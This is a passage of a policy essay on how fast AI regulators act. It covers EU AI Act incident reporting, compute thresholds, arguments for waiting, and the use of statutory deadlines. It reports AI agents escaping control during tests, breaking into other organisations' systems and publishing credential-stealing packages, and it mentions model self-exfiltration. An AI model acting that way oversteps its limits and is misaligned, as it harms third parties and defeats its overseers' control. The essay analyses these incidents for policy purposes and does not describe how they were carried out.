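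The Commission also sent some companies guidance by letter on how outside evaluations should work. This quickly gave the Act some technical content, since a letter needs no consultation. But nobody else received the guidance or had a chance to comment on it.

By 9 November all the companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. Virkkunen said it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, this time about the summer's incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission asked about the incidents in October, so there may have been two rounds. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new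 frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the sources are right, the proceedings will open five or six months after the Hugging Face attack. That is fast for rulemaking, but the Commission spent much of that time finding out what had happened.

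### Which incidents developers had to report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic told it that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A Commission official said that both companies had told the office before the incidents became public, according to Euronext. The Commission could not yet fine developers when it received these first reports in July, so fear of an immediate penalty can't explain why the companies reported the incidents.

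But companies did not tell the AI Office about every incident. According to LawAI, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages in May 2026. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. In November Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. This does not contradict the official, who was speaking of two companies' disclosures in July, while Virkkunen was speaking of the whole series of incidents, including some at other companies.

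It is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report any of them. Developers of models with systemic risk must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU legislature wrote its definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it for the models inside them. An incident counts if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
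- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its July 2025 guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. The guidelines give the example of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. This implies that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. LawAI finds the broader reading persuasive because the purpose of reporting is to tell the regulator about risks it can't see. But neither document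 binds the EU's courts, which have not ruled on the question.

Another dispute is about which models the Act covers. In general it applies to models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was "not intended for public release". But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. A developer must report an incident to which its model contributed even indirectly, so Sol's involvement could be enough to require a report. To be useful, that report would have to describe the internal model too. OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident if the internal model had acted alone.

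Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so the Act's exemption for research may exclude them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. Four members of the European Parliament, including one of the Act's lead negotiators, argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

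The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the law applies from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express. LawAI adds that the Act requires developers to test their models against attack, so it would be odd if the Act did not cover what happens during those tests. The unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg described another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Under that argument, the Commission could penalise a developer even if the developer did not have to report the incident.

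The Commission's position seems reasonable, especially for models already on the market, but a developer could defend the narrower reading in good faith. The uncertainty lets developers report only the incidents they expect to become public anyway. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by amending its guidelines.

OpenAI might not have had to report the attack in California either. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires physical harm or a catastrophe, and the rest depends on the developer's judgement. LawAI recommends replacing these tests with a list of recognisable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a theft of unreleased weights, that developers would have to report even if no one was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including any trained with less than 10^26 operations.

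### The case against heavier reporting

Reporting takes time from the people who understand an incident best, often while they are still trying to contain it. A 72-hour deadline may produce a report full of guesses that the developer later has to correct. Hadfield accepts that governments must weigh the burden of disclosure against its benefits, and therefore proposes only a minimal set of facts for the register. But writing a few reports a year costs little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

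Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A useful report on an escaped agent explains how it got out, and that explanation could help attackers or a rival. Governments already hold sensitive business information in tax records, so the problem is manageable, but it grows with the number of recipients. LawAI complains that California can't share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. Wider sharing would help those developers protect themselves but make a leak more likely.

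More reports can make a regulator slower to notice the important ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 reports of near misses a year, 10 of which reveal a serious new danger. A quick screening catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only one in 12 of the flagged reports is serious, and the staff have to read all 108 to find the nine that are. A larger share would be serious if developers sent fewer trivial reports, but a vague duty to report, backed by large fines, encourages them to report everything.

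Heavier reporting duties might even reduce what developers know, because a company that must report every incident it notices has a reason not to look for them. To counter this, LawAI would require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and it suggests that regulators could be more lenient with companies that report everything. Aviation rules already protect people from sanctions when they report incidents. But a company can't expect leniency after a disaster, so the protection may be weakest for the incidents that regulators most need to hear about.

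These objections are strongest against duties to report near misses, or anything else a developer considers important, both of which LawAI also recommends. They are much weaker against a duty to report a short list of observable events. Few developers would struggle to recognise that their agent had attacked another company, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of such incidents without apparent harm to their trade secrets. A regulator could ask developers to report those events within days and near misses quarterly, though it might then learn too late of a run of near misses that pointed to an imminent accident.

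Neither arrangement lets a regulator check whether what it reads is true. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify how much computing power a developer has used and the results of its evaluations. Officials could check a computing power figure against outside evidence, such as the size of the developer's data centres, but to verify a test result they would usually need to rerun the test on the same model.

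## The cost of a late rule and the cost of a hasty one

A regulator that knows too little about new models can write a rule anyway or wait until it knows more. If it waits, developers may face no binding rule for a time, or they may have a legal duty that nobody can yet explain. When the rule arrives, it may suit older models or copy whatever developers have been doing in the meantime. But a hasty rule can forbid something useful or miss the real danger, and it may stay in force for years.

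### A period with no binding rule

In the first year that the EU AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, points out that the power to demand access to frontier models began just after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The legislature had chosen this gap, but it had the same effect as a delay by the Commission. In July the Commission depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it. With its later powers, it could have demanded access at least to the model that OpenAI had already released.

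It is harder to say whether enforceable duties would have prevented the attack. OpenAI did not intend its agents to escape, and the threat of a fine works best against conduct a company can foresee.

The gap is longer for older models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make any model they marketed before August 2025 comply with the Act, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Some of the companies that the AI Office questioned about missing summaries of training data may therefore not have broken the law yet.

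If the law allows whatever it does not forbid, developers are free to act until a regulator writes a rule, but if they need permission first, a slow regulator holds them up. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that wants AI regulators to show restraint, gives the example of General Motors. In January 2018 the company asked the US road-safety regulator to exempt a self-driving car from standards that assume a human driver. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment and had still not decided when General Motors withdrew the request in 2020. If Congress required approval before the release of a frontier model, a slow regulator would similarly keep developers from releasing their models and customers from using them.

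### Duties that nobody can explain yet

When a legislature sets the date a duty begins but leaves a regulator to explain the duty, the date can arrive before the explanation. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems partly because technical standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* adds that firms lacked guidelines and that member states had been slow to name the national authorities responsible.

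Late guidance can reward firms that delay compliance. Suppose two companies must each set up a testing process, which costs €1 million. The first does so immediately, with a 40% chance that the guidance will later require a different process and force it to start again, so its expected cost is €1.4 million. The second waits for the guidance and pays €1 million once. If the regulator feels unable to punish anyone for breaking a duty it has not explained, waiting is €400,000 cheaper on average.

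A late rule does less harm when a firm can work out most of the answer for itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment in the code about who inside a company manages systemic risk. Developers that follow the code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The Commission published the report, with a detailed checklist, on 28 October 2026, almost 15 months after the duties began and nearly three months after it gained the power to fine. A company could have made a reasonable attempt at assigning these responsibilities without the checklist, but it would have had much more trouble guessing which benchmark the regulator would accept as proof that a model was safe.

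### How a compute threshold ages

A rule can also become outdated before a regulator enforces it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023, when few models were near it. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least that much computation, and another 22 that it thinks fall below it but cannot rule out. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

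An exact public count is difficult because many developers no longer disclose how much computation they use. Epoch AI estimates the figure for some models from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model it puts at 2 × 10^25 could easily be just under the EU's threshold. The AI Office should have better figures from developers' notifications.

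The Commission appears not to have changed the threshold. An internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which might have made the law less dependent on compute. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's online copy of the Act, which includes amendments up to 27 July, still gives 10^25. Uuk's account of the 16 November meeting, where the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on enforcement and new capabilities, mentioned no new figure. For an amendment to be in force by December, the Commission would have had to adopt it by the start of September, unless Parliament and the Council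 waived their objection period.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to match California and New York, would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection is close to the number of models Epoch AI had found above 10^25 in mid-2025, although the two counts use slightly different definitions. The projection assumes that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. At that rate, the computation would grow about tenfold while a regulator spent 18 months raising a threshold by the same factor.

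A compute threshold that isn't updated covers more models each year, so it doesn't let developers avoid regulation as an outdated list of benchmarks might. But the regulator has to divide its attention among more models. The AI Office has just over 40 people in its safety unit, more than one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If the number of covered models tripled and the unit didn't grow, it would have fewer than one person for every two models.

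The threshold can also miss models, because training compute is a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly 100 times larger than the last. A higher threshold would free the AI Office from overseeing old models of little concern, but it could also exempt a new model that reached dangerous capabilities with less compute, unless the Commission noticed it in time to designate it individually.

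In the United States, an agency that kept its tests current might face a further delay. Federal law requires an agency to get White House approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher expect an AI regulator to need new approval whenever it revises its safety requirements. The steps they list could take up to 268 days in total. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the procedure.

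### When developers' practice becomes the standard

Developers keep making safety decisions while a regulator drafts its rules. They write frameworks, choose tests and decide who may use a dangerous model, so a regulator that acts late finds these practices already in place.

The law may then adopt the safety standards that developers have already written. Mark and Scher call OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "incomplete but ready templates" for legally required safety tests. They add that if developers challenged the tests in court as a restriction on speech, the government could cite the industry's own standards as evidence that it had targeted the risks narrowly. A regulator with little time and few engineers would find these templates attractive. But it would start from thresholds that developers had chosen for themselves, and it would need good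 evidence to justify stricter ones.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes a similar overlap in Europe. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted partners, saying it wanted to limit misuse and give defenders time to prepare. The article treats this as the kind of staged access that European guidance on systemic risk recommends. Regulators and a developer could have reached such an obvious precaution independently, so the overlap doesn't prove that regulators copied Anthropic.

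The law can also influence developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators inside AI companies and for permission to coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier. Developers are most likely to set the standard where the law has little detail, as with the safety frameworks that California and New York leave them to write.

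### The case for holding back

ICLE's argument for waiting rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. A regulator that acts early commits itself to a view of the technology that may be wrong. Its rule may block harmless uses and also miss the real harm, which economists call targeting errors. Firms that build their products around a bad rule may then resist changing it, and officials have no signal like falling sales from which to learn that the rule has failed. In the meantime, ICLE would have agencies apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety.

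ICLE's main precedent is commercial human spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making safety rules for such flights until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected the public on the ground, while operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this arrangement with helping to create an industry of reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers. It does not compare this outcome with what would have happened under earlier rules, and passenger-safety rules presumably would not have covered rockets that carry only cargo anyway.

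ICLE also cites an estimate that conflicting state privacy laws could cost American firms more than $1 trillion over ten years. But those costs come from states making different rules, which they could do just as easily after a long wait.

The spaceflight precedent fits frontier models poorly on consent. Space tourists agree to the danger, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have consented either.

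Mark and Scher object more broadly that if an AI system became more capable than people and escaped their control, there might be no later opportunity to write a better rule. Governments have often regulated after disasters from which society could recover and learn. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and it passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis. On this view, option value favours early action, because a legislature can repeal a bad rule but cannot reverse a catastrophe. The strength of the objection depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, which experts dispute, and a bad rule isn't always easy to repeal.

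A regulator also learns little by waiting unless somebody collects the evidence. ICLE accepts this and describes forbearance as an active effort to gather information. But regulators often learn of harms only if firms have to report them, so they may need a reporting rule early, even if they leave the rules on testing until later. ICLE also recommends that AI rules expire unless a legislature renews them, which would weaken its case for waiting because a mistaken rule would do less lasting damage.

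### Letting the technology wait

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should manage a technology while people are still learning about it. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. At each date, a firm chooses how far to scale the technology up, by deploying it more widely or developing it further, and cannot scale it back down.

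Society learns about a technology by using it more widely and by letting time pass. A million new users may expose a fault that testers missed, but if the technology is harmful, much of the damage is done by then. Waiting reveals side effects that take months to appear at any scale, but people go without the benefits in the meantime. The two kinds of evidence can also interact, since a later discovery may change what an earlier test result meant.

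The firm wants to scale up faster than society does, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows at the time, and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm pays no tax or penalty for scaling within the cap.

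An example with invented numbers shows why the regulator can leave the firm alone below the cap. Suppose the next step in scaling brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 10 if it is harmful, while the firm receives the whole gain but bears only half the loss. Society would want to stop once the chance of harm passed 50%, but the firm would stop only once it passed about 67%. So if private test results persuade the firm to stop, society would want it to stop too, and the regulator doesn't need to see those results to benefit from them.

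Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how greedy it is. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a developer that expects a regulator to give way will plan for it. The case for a cap is stronger if delay also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

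ICLE wants to keep options open by having the regulator wait while the technology spreads. Koh and Sanguanmoo share that aim, but their speed limit would hold back the technology while society learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model doesn't cover where the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it, and they leave these questions to democratic debate. They also doubted that AI needed a cap at the time. In their June 2026 version, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they said that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that a 2023 call to pause large experiments looked premature in hindsight. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the pressure that rivals put on each other to scale.

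The regulator in the model can also revise the cap instantly and at no cost. A real regulator that took 18 months to make each revision would leave the old cap in force while the evidence changed. If the technology turned out to be safe, developers and their customers would lose the benefits of further scaling. If it turned out to be dangerous, the old cap would at least prevent that scaling. A slow regulator is therefore less dangerous to the public when a cap already exists than when there is no rule.

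### How long should a regulator wait?

A simple formula shows what the answer depends on:

cost = h·t + p0·L·e^(−kt)

Here t is the delay in months and h is the harm that occurs each month without a rule. If the regulator acted today, it would have a chance p0 of making a bad rule, which would cost L. That chance falls as the regulator learns, and k measures how fast. Waiting increases the total harm from having no rule but reduces the expected cost of a bad one.

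Take invented values of h = 2, p0 = 0.5, L = 100 and k = 0.1, so that the chance of a bad rule halves about every seven months. Waiting initially costs 2 units a month in harm and saves 5 units a month in expected mistakes (0.1 × 0.5 × 100). The saving shrinks as the regulator learns, and the regulator should act when it has fallen to 2. The best delay is therefore:

t = ln(k·p0·L/h) / k

This gives about nine months. If the result is zero or negative, the regulator should act at once.

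| Assumptions | Best delay | Cost of acting at once | Cost at the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 9 months | 50 | 38 |
| Harm of 4 a month | 2 months | 50 | 49 |
| Slower learning (k = 0.04) | None | 50 | 50 |
| Harm starts at 2 a month and doubles every four months | 3 months | 50 | 45 |

When the regulator learns slowly, waiting has no net benefit, because the first month of delay does as much harm as it prevents. Very fast learning also shortens the best delay, to about five months with k = 0.5, because the regulator soon knows most of what it needs. In the last row, monthly harm doubles as often as task horizons have recently been doubling. Nobody knows whether harm grows with capability in this way, but if it does, a regulator has much less time.

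How long to wait depends heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. A harm of 2 a month could stand for a 1% monthly chance of a disaster that does 200 in harm. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% should want to wait 32 months, while someone who puts it at 10% should want a rule today, even if they agree about everything else, including how well regulators learn.

If a rulemaking takes 18 months, it already lasts twice as long as the best delay in the first row. The regulator should then start immediately instead of waiting, and learn during the process, as long as it can still change the draft near the end.

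The formula also assumes that the regulator gets only one attempt. If it can issue an interim rule and correct it easily, a mistake costs less. With the other values unchanged, waiting is no longer worthwhile if a bad rule costs 40 or less. Reporting duties probably meet that condition more easily than a ban, because a regulator can shorten a form next year but can't give a developer back a year of lost sales.

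### A simulation of the EU's timetable

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) uses a simulation with the dates of the AI Act to compare two ways of reducing delay. One S-shaped curve represents the spread of AI, and another represents how much of it institutions cover. The "social burden" is the area between the curves where the AI curve is higher.

Kim measures time from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU's Act entered into force 1.67 years later, and its rules then take two years to roll out. Starting a year earlier would reduce the burden by 64.2%, while halving the rollout to one year would reduce it by only 30.3%. Kim concludes that legislators should start early, perhaps with guidelines, and worry less about making the law perfect.

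Kim defines the midpoint of the institutional curve as the starting lag plus half the rollout time, so cutting a year from the lag moves the midpoint a year earlier, while cutting a year from the rollout moves it six months earlier. The roughly two-to-one advantage of starting early follows from this definition, not from data. The simulation's 10,001 points are moments along the time axis, not observations.

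The exact percentages depend on when AI spreads. Kim assumes that AI had reached half of its eventual extent one year after ChatGPT's launch, which implies more than 98% by the end of November 2026. Few people who follow AI would accept that. The table shows what the same formulas give if the halfway point comes later.

| AI reaches half its eventual extent | Start one year earlier | Halve the rollout |
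|---|---|---|
| 1 year after ChatGPT (Kim's assumption) | Burden falls 64% | Burden falls 30% |
| 2 years after | Burden falls 95% | Burden falls 40% |
| 3 years after | Burden falls 100% | Burden rises 27% |

In the last row, a faster rollout makes things worse because of an oddity of the curves. A steeper curve through the same starting point is lower before that point, so institutions cover less in the early years.

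Kim warns that the figures illustrate a structure and are not precise predictions. More seriously, the simulation counts every gap between AI and its rules as a burden but never counts the harm from a bad rule, so its results could not have supported waiting under any assumptions. Kim's advice to begin with simple guidelines may still be sensible, but the reason would be that guidelines are easy to correct.

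### What nobody has measured

Neither the simulation nor the cost formula includes data on harm from AI, so they cannot show that a late AI rule caused damage or that an earlier one would have prevented it. The European cases don't show this either. The attack on Hugging Face happened before the Commission could impose fines, but the timing doesn't prove that the lack of fines caused it. The cases also don't show how much firms spent guessing what unexplained duties required, or whether a higher compute threshold would have helped the AI Office notice dangerous models sooner.

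Studies of drug-review deadlines offer some evidence on the effects of hasty decisions, but regulators of frontier models have made too few decisions for a similar study. Comparing American states would not help much, because the same developers sell the same models in every state, and a rule in California may change what a company does everywhere.

Under the AI Act's transitional period, a model marketed in July 2025 has two more years to comply than one marketed that August. Researchers could check whether developers tested and documented the later models more thoroughly, but they would have only a few models on each side of the cutoff, and some developers may have rushed a release to get the extra time.

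## Deadlines, and what happens when they are missed

When Congress delegates a decision to an agency, it can suggest a date or require one. In immigration law, for example, Congress said only that officials "should" finish processing applications for benefits within 180 days. An agency that misses a suggested date breaks no law, although a court may weigh the delay against it. A statutory deadline requires the agency to act by the date, which makes a court order easier to obtain. A hammer provision adds a fallback rule that takes effect automatically, without a lawsuit, if the agency is late.

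Hammers appear to be the most effective of these devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress seldom uses them. It sets no deadline for the vast majority of federal rules, perhaps because agencies usually know better than Congress how long a technical question will take.

### What a date achieves on its own

The main evidence on ordinary deadlines comes from Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law*. About 8% of the federal rulemakings in their data had a statutory deadline. Congress imposed most of these deadlines on a handful of agencies, with more than 600 at the EPA alone, and tended to set them for more important rules. On average, a deadline shortened a rulemaking by around 100 days, or about a fifth of the 511-day average, though the effect at many agencies was smaller.

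Agencies in the same data missed most of their deadlines, but a deadline can speed up an agency's work even when the agency misses it. Suppose Congress gives an agency 365 days to finish a rule that would otherwise take 511, and the deadline leads the agency to finish in 411. The rule counts as a missed deadline because it is 46 days late, but the public gets it 100 days sooner than it would have without the deadline.

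A deadline with the average effect would shorten an 18-month rulemaking enough that the lead on Epoch AI's index would change 9 times during it instead of 11. The choice of agency may matter more. Without a deadline, the Department of Agriculture took 400 days on average and the Department of Health and Human Services took 817, although the two departments write different kinds of rules.

The 100-day estimate may be too low or too high, because Congress does not assign deadlines at random. If it assigns them to important rules, which tend to be difficult, comparing those rules with others could understate the effect of deadlines. But Congress may also hold more hearings on those rules or give the agency more money for them, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

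Atherley cites a 2012 study by Stéphane Lavertu and Susan Webb Yackee that seems to contradict Gersen and O'Connell, because it links deadlines to more delay. Lavertu and Yackee's explanation is that agencies with a deadline set over-optimistic target dates and then miss them. An agency could therefore finish sooner than it would have without a deadline and still fall further behind its own plan.

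Some of the time saved comes from skipping steps. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with deadlines were more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. A deadline alone doesn't give an agency good cause to do this, but courts have allowed it when the date was very close and the statute especially complicated. Other research that Atherley cites found that agencies under deadline produced weaker analysis of their rules' costs and benefits. An agency that skipped public comment on a rule for testing AI models would save months, but developers' engineers would have no chance to point out a badly designed test before it took effect.

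Deadlines also take staff from other work, and they become less effective if Congress sets too many at once. When almost every task has a deadline, the agency can no longer use deadlines to decide what to do first. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the EPA missed the deadline for 256 of 338 required actions, or 76%, according to figures from Congress's auditor that Wu cites.

In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) treat lateness as a management problem. Their data cover all the rules with statutory deadlines in the government's published agenda from 1995 to 2012. In their account, managers arrange the agency's work within the limits of its capacity and political feasibility, and they consider delay in terms of the political calendar as well as the administrative one. For example, a rule that is eight months late may still come out before an election,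 while the legislators who asked for it are in office to defend it.

Many deadlines are too short. Atherley notes that Congress often demands action within two years, while agencies take an average of 500 to 600 days to turn a proposal into a final rule. A two-year deadline therefore leaves about six months to write the proposal. New York took almost that long to announce DIGIT's first full-time employee.

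A legislature can also set a recurring deadline. The Department of Energy has to review some of its energy-efficiency standards every six years. Six years would be far too long for a compute threshold, but a deadline every year or two would make it clear when the European Commission was late, which the AI Act's "when necessary" does not.

### A ban and a draft that became law

In the early 1980s, many members of Congress believed that the EPA's leaders were too lenient with the companies they regulated. Congress responded with the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, which set at least 44 deadlines for the agency, according to Mastrodimos. The law backed some of these deadlines with bans. Companies would have to stop disposing of certain hazardous wastes on land unless the EPA decided within 32 months that protecting people and the environment did not require a ban. The agency also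 had 45 months to issue rules on injecting certain wastes into deep wells, and if it failed, injecting them would become illegal too.

A waste company usually benefits from a late rule because it can keep using its old methods in the meantime. Under the 1984 law, a late rule could put the company out of business, so it had reason to give the EPA data and press the agency to finish. The EPA issued its rule on the wastes with the 32-month limit in July 1987, the month it was due. In a later court case, the agency acknowledged that the hammers meant it had to act promptly.

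In the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*, the U.S. Congress chose a milder fallback for the FDA, which had often missed deadlines. The agency had 12 months to propose rules for nutrition labels on packaged food and 24 months to finish them. If it missed the second deadline, its proposed rules would become final.

The FDA's 24-month deadline fell on 8 November 1992. The agency published a final rule, *Food Labeling* (1993), 59 days later, on 6 January 1993, and said it would apply the main requirements from 8 May 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service, Elizabeth Magill, a law professor who studied the episode, concluded that the FDA had "substantially" met the deadline. Labelling had moved to or near the top of the agency's agenda.

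Magill found that, as a result, the FDA neglected some of its other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time to settle certain scientific questions. Her study covers one agency and one law, so it can't show how much of this would have happened anyway. But an agency with a fixed number of scientists can hardly move them to one subject without taking them off another.

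The two fallbacks also put pressure on different people. The 1984 ban threatened almost everyone who used the old disposal methods, while the 1990 fallback threatened only those who disliked the FDA's draft. A food company that preferred the draft to any likely revision would have gained from delay. Officials who liked their own draft could have let the date pass and avoided answering objections to it. If the FDA had never published a proposal, there would have been no draft to become final.

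Congress has also withheld money to pressure agencies to finish rules. A spending law for 1988 withheld part of the budget of certain Transportation Department offices until the department issued a final rule. This could work on officials who were stalling, but it would make an office that was late because it had too few staff even less able to finish.

### What a hammer could do for an AI rule

Wu points out that a hammer requires the legislature to write the fallback rule itself, even though it delegated the decision because it didn't know what the rule should be. A ban is easy to write, but banning frontier models because an agency was slow to specify tests would be an extreme response. The 1990 approach is gentler because the agency's own draft becomes the fallback. But the draft would be a year old when it became final, and frontier models could have changed a great deal by then. That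 delay was less of a problem for the FDA, because the food on supermarket shelves hardly changed between its proposal and its final rule.

A fallback rule that takes effect when an agency misses its deadline would work better for AI if it were simple and did not become outdated quickly. For example, if an agency failed to design an incident-reporting form on time, the statute could require developers to send a plain description of each incident within 72 hours. Developers who wanted a more convenient form would then have a reason to help the agency finish it. The fallbacks in the EU AI Act instead let the European Commission step in when the people drafting standards or codes are late.

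Hammers are most useful when Congress distrusts the agency. *A Race for the Regs* finds that Congress sets more ordinary deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. But Congress passed both the 1984 and 1990 hammers under divided government. Two laws are weak evidence, but from January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president and may see similar reasons to write hammers into an AI law. The president would have reason to veto such a law.

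Wu recommends rewarding agencies that meet their deadlines. An agency that expects a lawsuit spends months building a record that will satisfy a judge, and a deadline doesn't reduce that work. Congress could promise that courts would review a rule less strictly, or not at all, if the agency issued it on time. Gersen and O'Connell say that some courts already relax their review when an agency was under a deadline, but agencies can't count on this. Wu searched federal appeals court decisions that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual standard of review, and only two of 103 suggested that a judge might be more lenient because of the deadline.

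Lighter review would work best as a reward for an agency that shares Congress's aims but lacks the resources to act quickly. An agency that disagreed with Congress could use it to issue a bad rule that nobody could challenge. For frontier models, lighter review seems reasonable for a reporting form, but it is much harder to justify for a rule that could keep a model off the market, because a developer would have little protection against a careless decision.

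### Deadlines on drug reviews

A regulator that approves products one at a time has a new deadline for every application, which gives researchers many decisions to compare. They have studied the FDA's reviews of new drugs most closely.

In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress made drug companies pay fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted time targets for most of its reviews, initially 12 months for a standard application and 6 months for a drug that promised an important advance. The FDA can meet a target without approving the drug, for instance by asking the company for more evidence. If it misses the target, the drug stays off the market. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so if the FDA were often late, it would risk losing the money that pays its reviewers.

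Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before these dates. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
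| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues at least one dosage form | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, for example, odds 5.5 times as high would mean about 10% of the drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are wide because withdrawals and new warnings are rare, so the true effect could be small or very large.

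FDA staff objected in the same journal that the data contained errors about individual drugs and that accurate data did not support the conclusion. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data but maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. The original ratios are therefore unreliable estimates of the size of the effect.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that approvals bunched before the deadline and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short deliberation late in a review.

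Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve easy drugs early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline are riskier whatever the reviewers do. But drugs approved after the deadline had waited even longer, so if difficulty explained everything, they should have had at least as many problems. Their presence in the comparison group makes it less likely that difficulty is the whole explanation, but that group also included early approvals, so the comparison can't settle the question.

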